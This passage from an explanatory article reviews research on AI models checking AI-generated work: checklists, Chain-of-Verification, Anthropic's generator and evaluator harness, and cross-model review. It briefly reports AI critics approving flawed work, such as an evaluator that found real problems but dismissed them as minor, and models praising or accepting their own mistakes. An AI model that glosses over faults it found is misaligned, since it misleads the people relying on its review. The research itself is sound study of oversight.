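The weaker reviewers gained the most from the long prompt. It also changed how the model worked in Claude Code, which can run programs. On the astrophysics papers, the model wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the results, whereas with the one-sentence request it wrote none, despite having the same tools. But a longer prompt isn't necessarily better. With a more concise version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, which was more than with the full prompt, and 76.1% of the machine learning errors, which was somewhat fewer.

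Even a brief instruction can help a model find more errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning papers and had two older models review them. Telling the models to compare the abstract with the results, and the text with the figures, raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%, though they still missed more than three quarters of the errors.

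The main contrary result comes from software. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared a 54-kilobyte review protocol with a single sentence asking for design and security defects. Kwon fixed the analysis in advance and ran 184 reviews with two Claude models. Reviews using the protocol found a smaller share of the known defects, by 7.3 percentage points when partial matches counted and by 6.3 points when only full matches did, though the 6.3-point gap could have been due to chance. Using the larger model raised the rate of full matches by 16.7 points.

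In an earlier, smaller experiment by Kwon, the protocol fully matched two of eight known defects, while the one-sentence prompt matched none. When Kwon repeated the experiment in separate sessions, with a grader who didn't know which prompt had produced each review, the protocol's lead shrank to one match in 24.

The choice of faults may explain part of the conflict. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of the same four types that their long prompt covers, and Alharbi's instruction names the comparisons that expose many of the planted errors. Kwon used a quality engineer's notes and publicly disclosed security defects, which nobody had designed to fit the protocol. A checklist should do best when its author knows what kinds of fault to expect, as in the first two tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kwon's protocol covers security. Kwon's test was also small, with 16 known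 defects, and the models almost never found four of them under any instructions.

In one real case, the engineer noted that a document appeared to break off in the middle of a section. No item in Kwon's protocol covers this fault. The protocol has headings for design, security, interfaces and maintainability, but none for completeness. In the earlier experiments, the model missed this fault every time, with either prompt.

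Detailed prompts can also cause more false rejections. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measured a rise of 5.4 percentage points.

### Checklists that the model writes

A fixed checklist suits work that comes in a standard form. For other work, a model can write the checklist itself. *AutoChecklist* (2026) provides a toolkit for this. The model receives the request, and sometimes the draft, and returns questions for the critic to answer. For a request about mountains, one question might be "Does the answer give Everest's height as 8,849 metres?" Such a question depends on the model's own knowledge, so if the model has the height wrong, the critic will reject a correct answer.

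Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight models that were grading answers. When choosing the better of two answers, six of the eight models agreed least with human graders when they had no checklist. Using a checklist only where a model's repeated verdicts disagreed often worked best. When the models scored answers from 1 to 5, this selective use brought no significant gain, and no single way of writing the checklists was consistently best. The study measured agreement with human graders rather than fault-finding, so it offers little evidence about how many errors a critic would catch.

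### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used model-written questions to correct factual errors. The method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions, in the better versions without seeing the draft.
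4. It revises the draft in the light of the answers.

For example, when asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton. The check question was "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and the answer, Chicago, exposed the mistake.

Hiding the draft in the third step matters because a model tends to repeat a mistake that is in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 65B to list people with a given profession and birthplace. Without any checking, 17% of the names were correct. This rose to 29% when the model wrote and answered its questions with the draft in the prompt, and to 36% when it answered them from a prompt without the draft, which is in effect a small fresh session.

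Asking for one fact at a time also helps. Only about 17% of the names in the model's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

The checking removed some correct material too. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of over a third. The results were better for biographies. With an extra step that compared each answer with the draft, the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore had about nine supported facts both before and after, but the number of unsupported facts fell by about half.

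On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct after open check questions and 19% after yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim phrased as a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true. The gap is small, and newer models are better at rejecting false statements, as GPT 5.4 did with most of the false basketball scores. But open questions take no extra work, so the library checklist could ask what the percentages add up to instead of whether they add up to 100.

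### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

The most structured instructions give the critic criteria, a pass mark for each and examples of graded work. The critic returns scores, a verdict and reasons. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic and calls the critic an evaluator.

Rajasekaran began with web page design, where Claude tended to praise its own mediocre work. Both the generator and the critic received four criteria:

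- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices, as opposed to templates and habits typical of AI, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether the technical basics, such as spacing and contrast, are sound.
- Functionality: whether users can find what they need and complete tasks without guessing.

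Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so Rajasekaran gave the other two criteria more weight. Examples with detailed scores brought the critic's judgements closer to Rajasekaran's own. In each of 5 to 15 rounds, the critic opened the page in a browser, used it, took screenshots and wrote a critique for the next version. One museum website was polished but ordinary after nine rounds. In the tenth, the generator scrapped it and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms.

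Even the first versions, produced before the critic had done anything, were noticeably better than pages from a generator without the criteria. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" also had the side effect of pushing the designs towards a similar look.

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner to expand a request of a few sentences into a specification. Before writing each part of the program, the generator agreed with the critic on what "done" would mean. The generator proposed what to build and how to test it. According to Prabaker and Wilson (2026), *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, the critic then challenged excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases until the two agreed. The agreement for the level editor in a program for making video games had 27 criteria.

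The critic tested the running program by clicking through it as a user would. It also scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and failed the work if any score fell below its threshold. Its findings could be very specific. For example, it reported that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging.

In early runs, the critic found real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to prevent them. This took several rounds, and the final critic still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Even so, Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

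In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built the game-making program twice. Working alone, it took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the resulting game did not respond to the controls. The full system took six hours and cost $200, and it produced a playable game with some flaws. But this was one run of each, and the full system also had a planner that turned the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the critic contributed. The critic was probably not the main expense. In a later project with itemised costs, the critic's three reviews cost about $10 out of $125.

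That later project used a stronger model, Opus 4.6. Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into parts and had the critic review the whole program after each build. On tasks that the new model handled reliably on its own, the critic was an unnecessary expense. It still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's abilities. In a music production program, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the tasks that need a critic are probably harder now.

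### What instructions cannot add

The music program also shows a limit on what instructions can do. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the program was well developed but the music was poor. A more demanding criterion for melody would not have helped, because Claude could operate the controls but couldn't hear the result.

A checklist redirects a model's attention but adds nothing to what the model knows. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit their method's gains, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that it may confirm wrong answers without outside data. In the biography test, Llama with Chain-of-Verification beat PerplexityAI, which searches for sources, on common facts but lost to it on very rare ones.

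The citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted show this limit most clearly. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of those in astrophysics papers and 29% of those in machine learning papers. The long prompt raised the machine learning figure to 58%, but astrophysics was no better, at 18%. The researchers suggest that models know the machine learning literature better, and that general knowledge of the field was enough to detect more of the errors there.

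Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers, but its logs show that it never did. Even with the long prompt, it caught only 27% of the citation errors. The researchers' own system, which combines models from several developers and always reads the cited papers, caught 47%.

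## Using a different model as the critic

A different model may have knowledge that the original model lacks and that instructions can't supply. Developers train their models on different data and with different methods, so one model may notice a mistake that another misses. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the documentation for a critic built into a programming tool, says that a different model is "less likely to share the same blind spots" as the one that did the work.

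### Ability and difference

The claim is hard to test because changing the model usually also changes how good the critic is. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request, the models caught between 11.9% and 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. The models were reviewing other people's papers, so none of that spread came from models overlooking their own mistakes.

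A second review can also help when the same model does it, and *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why. Several attempts at a task may disagree, which can show the critic where to look. The critic can concentrate on particular claims and look up sources that the generator never opened. Experience from earlier checks can also guide later ones without further training. However, a fault will survive if no check covers the claim that contains it.

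A fair test would have two models review both their own work and each other's. Suppose it gave these invented figures for recall:

| | A's work | B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 40% | 50% |
| Critic B | 60% | 50% |

Replacing critic A with critic B raises recall on A's work by 20 points. Half of the gain comes from B's greater ability, since B averages 55% over the two columns and A averages 45%. The other half comes from the pairing, because the models average 55% on each other's work and 45% on their own. Most studies of cross-model review fill in only the first column, which isn't enough to separate the effect of ability from the effect of pairing.

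### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with 37 models and nine benchmarks covering logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. The models solved problems and judged their own answers, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families.

Lu and colleagues call the generator a solver. A user can keep asking the solver for an answer until the verifier accepts one, and the benefit of doing so is the verifier gain:

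verifier gain = precision of accepted answers − solver accuracy

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Suppose the solver gets 60 of 100 answers right. A verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so its precision is 54/70, or 77%, a gain of 17 points. A more lenient verifier accepts 57 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 57/89, or 64%, a gain of only 4 points.

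A verifier's accuracy can be misleading. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

The formula tends to overstate what repeated attempts achieve, because another attempt doesn't help with a question that the solver always gets wrong. It is still a useful guide, because when Lu and colleagues ran the full procedure on 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per question, the pairings with a higher calculated gain tended to improve more.

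The gain from verification was largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families and smallest when a model verified its own answers. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. Compared with weaker models, they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

One possible reason is that strong reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can detect, asking it to check again is unlikely to add much. But the presence of these phrases doesn't show whether the checks worked.

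In 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers, and so helped less, when their own solutions resembled the solver's. Training the Qwen models for reasoning made them better at verifying other families' answers but reduced their gain from checking their own. Part of that reduction is inevitable, since a more accurate solver leaves less room for improvement, but the trained models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

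These results favour an outside verifier, though they don't fully separate the effect of using a different model family from the effect of differences in ability. Each verifier's ability stays the same across the three settings, but the solvers change. A strong verifier that judges other families is mostly judging weaker models, which have more room for improvement and may make more obvious mistakes. That alone could produce a larger gain when the verifier and solver come from different families.

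The family labels are also imperfect, because the models labelled DeepSeek are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Some cross-family pairings therefore share an origin, which should, if anything, make the cross-family advantage look smaller than it is.

Gains were larger for logic and mathematics than for factual questions, even with an outside verifier. This suggests that a second model may be less useful for supplying missing facts, although the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and today's leading models contain far more factual knowledge.

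Several outside models can also vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among models from other families to choose between candidate answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. On all seven benchmarks, this worked better than having DeepSeek-V3.2 verify its own answers. But the study compares a panel with a single verifier, so the advantage may come partly from using more models.

### Song's cross-model experiment

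In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested three outside critics on whole documents rather than short answers. The test reused the thirty pieces by Claude Opus 4.6 from the earlier fresh-session experiment, with the same 150 planted errors. Song classed GPT-5.4 as the strongest critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro as capable and Gemini 2.5 Flash as lightweight.

Each outside critic reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it. With the four earlier same-model conditions, this made ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song left out 14 failed calls and the earlier run whose records nobody could verify.

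The table shows the conditions in which the critic saw either the work alone or the work and the request.

| Critic | F1, work alone | F1, work and request | Precision, work alone | Recall, work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the generator) | 28.6% | 23.8% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |

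GPT-5.4's best score, 32.3%, was not significantly higher than the 28.6% that Claude achieved in a fresh session, but thirty pieces are too few to rule out a modest advantage. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors, but with somewhat lower precision.

Using a different model as the critic was not an advantage in itself. The three outside critics averaged 29.4% when given only the work, barely above Claude. Their scores followed Song's ranking of their ability, and the lightweight critic with the request scored 24.0%, below Claude's 27.1% for a single review in the old session. The 8.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was larger than any gap between Claude and an outside critic given the same material, except the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 when both had the request.

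#### Two reviews

A second model looks more useful when a user can run two reviews. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22 points).

But a single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors in the run that Song used for this comparison, as many as two Claude reviews did. Much of the pair's advantage could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better critic.

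The control is two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where both succeeded, they matched 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair matched 82. The mixed pair's lead of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment shows that replacing one of Claude's reviews with one by GPT-5.4 is worthwhile, but not whether Claude should do the other.

The headline figure also comes from a good run. Claude's three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs were combined, mixed pairs covered 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews covered 30.0% to 42.7%, so every mixed pair covered more than any Claude pair. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the best mixed pair raised coverage by only 1.3 points.

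#### Code and documents

The overall scores conceal a reversal between kinds of work. The table gives F1 for ten pieces of each kind.

| Kind of work | Claude, work alone | GPT-5.4, work alone | GPT-5.4, with request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| Technical documents | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 38.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% | 25.6% |

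Claude did best on its own programs. Song suggests that the generator may have an understanding of the code's patterns that an outsider lacks. Claude's advantage was in precision, though. With the request, 46.9% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%).

On the technical documents, all six outside conditions beat all four same-model ones. Even the lightweight critic did so despite its poor overall score, which ability alone doesn't easily explain. This is the experiment's best evidence that using a different model helps in itself, but it is tentative because there were only ten documents and no significance test.

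#### Withholding the request

Song also tested whether an outside critic does better without the original request. Removing the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for the lightweight Gemini model and 2.2 for the stronger one, but barely changed it for GPT-5.4. This may be because a critic that has the request focuses on checking the work against it and overlooks faults the request doesn't mention.

Song did not test these differences, and the result for the lightweight model depends heavily on how the failed calls are counted. Eight of the 14 failed calls were that model's reviews without the request. If those eight count as reviews that found nothing, the model's gain falls from 3.0 points to 0.9.

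GPT-5.4's overall average was steady, but without the request its score fell by 7.4 points on programs and rose by 10.4 on scripts. Withholding the request may therefore be a bad idea for code, where the critic needs to know what the program should do. Both figures are again averages over ten pieces.

#### False alarms from the critic's own ignorance

An outside critic also has gaps in its knowledge, which can cause false alarms that the generator would not raise. The outside critics raised 1,995 false alarms, and Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of them to what the critic did or did not know. In 136 of those 187, the critic claimed that a feature or tool associated with the generator did not exist.

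A tutorial about Claude's programming tools could easily cause this kind of false alarm. Claude may correctly name a recent command that is missing from the training data of another developer's model, which then reports the command as invented. Such cases made up about 7% of false alarms, and a user could settle many of them by checking the tool's documentation. The 7% is approximate because Song did not check the keyword search by hand.

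#### What limits the result

Song used one generator and one critic at each level of ability, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.4 did well because it is different from Claude or because it is a good critic. The reviews also ran in different software with different built-in instructions. GPT-5.4's software could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was working in, so Song can't rule out that GPT-5.4 had access to the list of planted errors, although none of its findings mentions the list.

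Another limit, more important for the idea of blind spots, is that Claude planted the errors itself, in separate sessions, and recorded the correct answer for each one. Most of them are therefore mistakes Claude could recognize, at least when it made them on purpose. A different model should be most useful for catching mistakes a generator makes from lack of knowledge. This experiment contains few of those by design, so its results may understate the value of cross-model review.

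Two smaller checks had conflicting results. In the first, Claude analyzed twelve news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed, and the critics looked for 43 known errors. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 24.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.8% and Claude 20.7%. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors and Claude 55.8%, but about 85% of each critic's findings were false alarms.

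In the second check, Song used published results from *ReaLMistake*, a benchmark of errors in model responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review from a different model raised recall by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The models dated from early 2024 and judged whole responses, so this is weak evidence against the main result.

### Second models in everyday use

Software companies have adopted cross-model review before these questions are settled. In April 2026, GitHub released an experimental critic called Rubber Duck for Copilot CLI, its AI programming tool. When a Claude model did the programming, GPT-5.4 reviewed its work. GitHub later added a Claude critic for GPT models, and Rubber Duck became generally available in June.

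The main model consults the critic at points where a correction is easy or especially useful: after it has drafted a plan, after a complicated change, and after it has written tests but before it runs them. It can also ask for help when it is stuck. The critic can read the project's files but can't change them. It sorts its findings by whether they would stop the work from succeeding, and is instructed to ignore style, formatting and naming. The main model then decides what to do about each finding.

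GitHub tested the arrangement on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. For example, if Sonnet had solved 40% of the problems and Opus 50%, Sonnet with Rubber Duck would have solved about 47.5%. The announcement doesn't give the actual scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

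The gains on hard problems were smaller than one might expect from the 74.7%. With the critic, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher on problems that involved three or more files and would normally take at least 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest ones.

Some of the critic's catches were valuable. In one change, it found a new scheduler that would exit immediately after starting, without running any jobs. In another, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which silently removed three of four categories from every search. A third change stopped storing a value that three other files still needed, which would have broken the email confirmation screen.

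GitHub did not report how Sonnet would have done with Sonnet as its critic, under the same instructions and at the same points. A fresh Claude session might have caught the faulty loop too. Testing Opus as the critic would also help show whether Sonnet needed a critic from a different model family or only a more capable one. Without these comparisons, the results support adding a critic to Sonnet but provide little evidence about which model to use.

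Microsoft uses the opposite pairing for research reports. According to Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026), GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and sound citations.

#### One developer's log

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's field report, has the same gap. Over about five weeks, Codex (OpenAI's programming tool), Grok or Gemini reviewed 51 changes or versions of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of these reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another's files.

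Claude checked each of the second models' findings against the code and judged about one in four to be wrong. The figure therefore depends on the judgement of the same model whose review had missed the bugs.

The developer rightly calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark". Claude's reviews ran at a medium effort setting. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Twelve of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs were of a single large change, and all the serious bugs came from about ten changes. Most importantly, nobody had Claude review the same changes a second time, which might also have found serious bugs.

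The developer's tests on past changes are closer to a controlled comparison. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four attempts at another task, at every effort setting tried. So running a model again can reproduce its mistake exactly. But these were mistakes in writing code, and a model may notice in review what it overlooked while writing. Changing the model didn't always help either, since none of the models passed the tests for one of the changes.

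In the post, paddo criticizes Anthropic's own code review, in which every AI reviewer is Claude, but quotes good figures from Anthropic. Between June and September, the team more than doubled the number of changes it accepted, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The team also uses automatic tests and human approval for risky changes, so these results aren't all due to Claude, but a review process can evidently work well without a second model.

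### Studies with a same-model critic

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's critique of its own output with critiques from other models, which the product tests did not do. The aim was to label images and text cheaply by having a model produce the labels and people correct those most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o did the labelling. GPT-4o and five models from other developers then served as critics, each estimating the probability that a label was wrong.

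The most detailed results cover 940 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, of which GPT-4o got about 283 wrong. For each critic, people checked the 283 answers it rated most suspicious. Fixing the number of checks makes the comparison fair, because a critic can't catch more errors just by flagging more answers.

| Critic | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (the generator) | 160 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 170 |
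| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 159 |
| LLaVA OneVision | 158 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 153 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 149 |
| Random choice | 85 |

GPT-4o caught 160 of its own errors, more than four of the five other models did. Those five averaged 158, so using one picked at random as the critic would not have helped on average. The best of them caught 170, a modest improvement.

In all six sets of images and text, the best outside critic raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o. The difference was substantial for car models (514 against 594) but trivial for emotions in text (299 against 302). However, this compares GPT-4o with the best of five other critics, which would usually beat it by luck even if all six were equally good. A user who has to choose a critic in advance can't count on picking the best one.

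These models are old now, and labelling an image is simpler than reviewing a report, but the study is still good evidence that a model can check its own work to some degree. When GPT-4o reviewed its own labels from a new prompt, it did nearly twice as well as chance in the detailed comparison.

#### Harder on a model's own reasoning

An audio benchmark gives more support to the idea of blind spots. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning about audio clips from six models. The same six models, among others, then acted as critics and marked each step as right or wrong. For each model, the researchers calculated

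self-critique gap = score on its own reasoning − score on other models' reasoning.

A negative gap means a model is worse at judging its own reasoning. Four of the six models had negative gaps. The gaps were widest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, which were the best critics overall. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the strongest models gained least from checking themselves.

But the comparison doesn't account for how hard each model's mistakes are to find. Strong models may make subtler errors, which would lower any critic's score on their reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare a model's score on its own reasoning with other critics' scores on the same reasoning, adjusting for how good each critic is.

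*Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a design of this kind for questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and all six then judged every wrong answer under the same prompt without being told which model wrote it, so the study covered every pairing of generator and verifier. After statistical adjustment for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing the generators' mistakes were, verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors.

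This is the best evidence here that a critic's difference from the generator matters, as well as its ability. The exact reason is unclear. A verifier might lack the knowledge to see the error, or it might find an answer in its own style more convincing. In either case, a different model would be more likely to reject the answer, provided it was good enough at the task.

#### When the outside critic makes things worse

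*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) write solutions to programming problems, then review their own drafts and each other's. It then checked whether the final versions produced after review passed the tests.

Claude was the stronger programmer. When it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones, a net gain of 21. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13. This net loss of 10 left Claude's drafts significantly worse than with no review. Claude's review of its own drafts was ineffective but avoided that loss.

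Part of the asymmetry is unavoidable, because the better programmer leaves fewer failures to fix and more working programs to break. The final results of the two mixed pairings also did not differ significantly. Even so, anyone who already uses the best available model for a task has reason to be careful with a weaker critic, especially one that can change the work directly.

The same model isn't always the stronger critic, though. GPT-5.5 was the weaker programmer in this study, but in Zubeldia's test it caught more of the planted errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor basis for choosing it as a critic.

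Lin and colleagues recommend trying the available models on a small set of examples with known answers, then using the best one as the generator and the second best as the critic. In their data, models that were better at labelling also tended to be better critics. However, in the audio study, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering questions but much weaker at finding faults in reasoning, so it is safer to test candidate critics directly on work with known faults.

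## How far two critics miss the same faults

A second critic helps only with faults that the first one misses, so a weaker critic that finds different faults can add more than a good one that finds the same faults.

### The joint-miss formula

Pick one fault at random from a piece of work. The chance that neither critic finds it is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance.

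If a miss by one critic doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other, their misses are independent. The covariance is then zero, and the share of faults both critics miss is the product of their separate miss rates. If the covariance is positive, their misses are correlated, and the share they both miss is larger than that product.

The covariance is usually positive because some faults are hard for any critic to find. Almost any critic will notice percentages that add up to 110 but may overlook a missing warning that the reader needed. A fault that the first critic misses is more likely to be a hard one, so the second critic is more likely to miss it too. This would happen even if the two critics had nothing in common, and shared training data can make the correlation stronger.

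The previous section described two reviews, one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, of work with 150 planted errors. This table gives Song's counts.

| | GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Claude missed 62.7% of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 0.627 × 0.573 = 35.9%, or about 54 errors, and the pair would have found about 96. In fact, both missed 65 (43.3%), and the pair found 85. The covariance of their misses is therefore 0.433 − 0.359 = 0.074, or 11 errors.

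GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors Claude found but only 31% of those Claude missed. Its overall recall of 43% therefore overstates how much it added to Claude's review.

The effect is stronger with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third critic. If its misses were independent, it should have found about 19 of the 65 errors the other two missed, given its usual recall, but it found two. Automatic scoring may explain part of this, because if the scoring program fails to recognise correct descriptions of an error, that error counts as missed by every critic.

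Changing the model seems to reduce the overlap. On average, two fresh Claude sessions both caught 52% of the errors that either caught, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Flash also found fewer errors, which by itself lowers the overlap.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Software engineers sometimes use two inspections to estimate the total number of faults, with a method called capture-recapture that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 50 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then later catches 40 fish and finds that 10 are marked. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 50 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which makes the total about 200.

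With two critics in place of the two catches, the formula is

estimated total = first count × second count / number found by both.

For Claude and GPT-5.4, this gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. The pair found 85, which would leave about 17. There were actually 150 errors, so 65 remained.

The estimate is too low because the same errors tend to be hard for both critics. Claude found 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found, or 55%, and the method uses this figure as Claude's recall on all the errors. But the errors GPT-5.4 found were easier than average, and Claude's real recall was 37%. A positive covariance always lowers the estimate in this way. In the extreme case, where two critics find the same 56 errors, the formula gives a total of 56, which would mean that they had missed none.

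Agreement between critics is poor evidence that a piece of work is nearly free of faults, since they may have found the same easy ones. The estimate of total faults based on their overlap is a safe minimum only if someone has first removed the false alarms. A false alarm from one critic raises that critic's count without adding to the overlap, which pushes the estimate up.

### Programs that failed together

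Engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, a method meant to make software safer. Separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, which then ran it on a million more.

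Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such tests, a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Knight and Leveson warn that the result comes from one fairly small program and may not hold for others.

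### Varying difficulty and different methods

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why such failures should be expected. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers then both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

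average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence, so the covariance equals the variance in difficulty. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same mathematics to finding faults in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000). When a critic reviews the same work in two fresh sessions, θ is the chance that one session misses a particular fault. Suppose θ is 0.9 for half of the faults and 0.3 for the other half. Each session misses 60% of the faults on average, so if the misses were independent, both sessions would miss the same fault 36% of the time. The actual figure is 45%, the average of 0.9² and 0.3².

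A second critic with different strengths can make the covariance negative. Suppose it is good at catching the faults that the first usually misses, and bad at catching the ones that the first usually finds. The chance that both miss is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% for every fault, which is better than the 36% under independence. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, similarly proved that program versions written by deliberately different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

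A railway experiment reported by Littlewood and colleagues suggests that this can happen in practice. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing how the program behaved. The table shows the share of faults that a pair of reviews would miss.

| Pair of reviews | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
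| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

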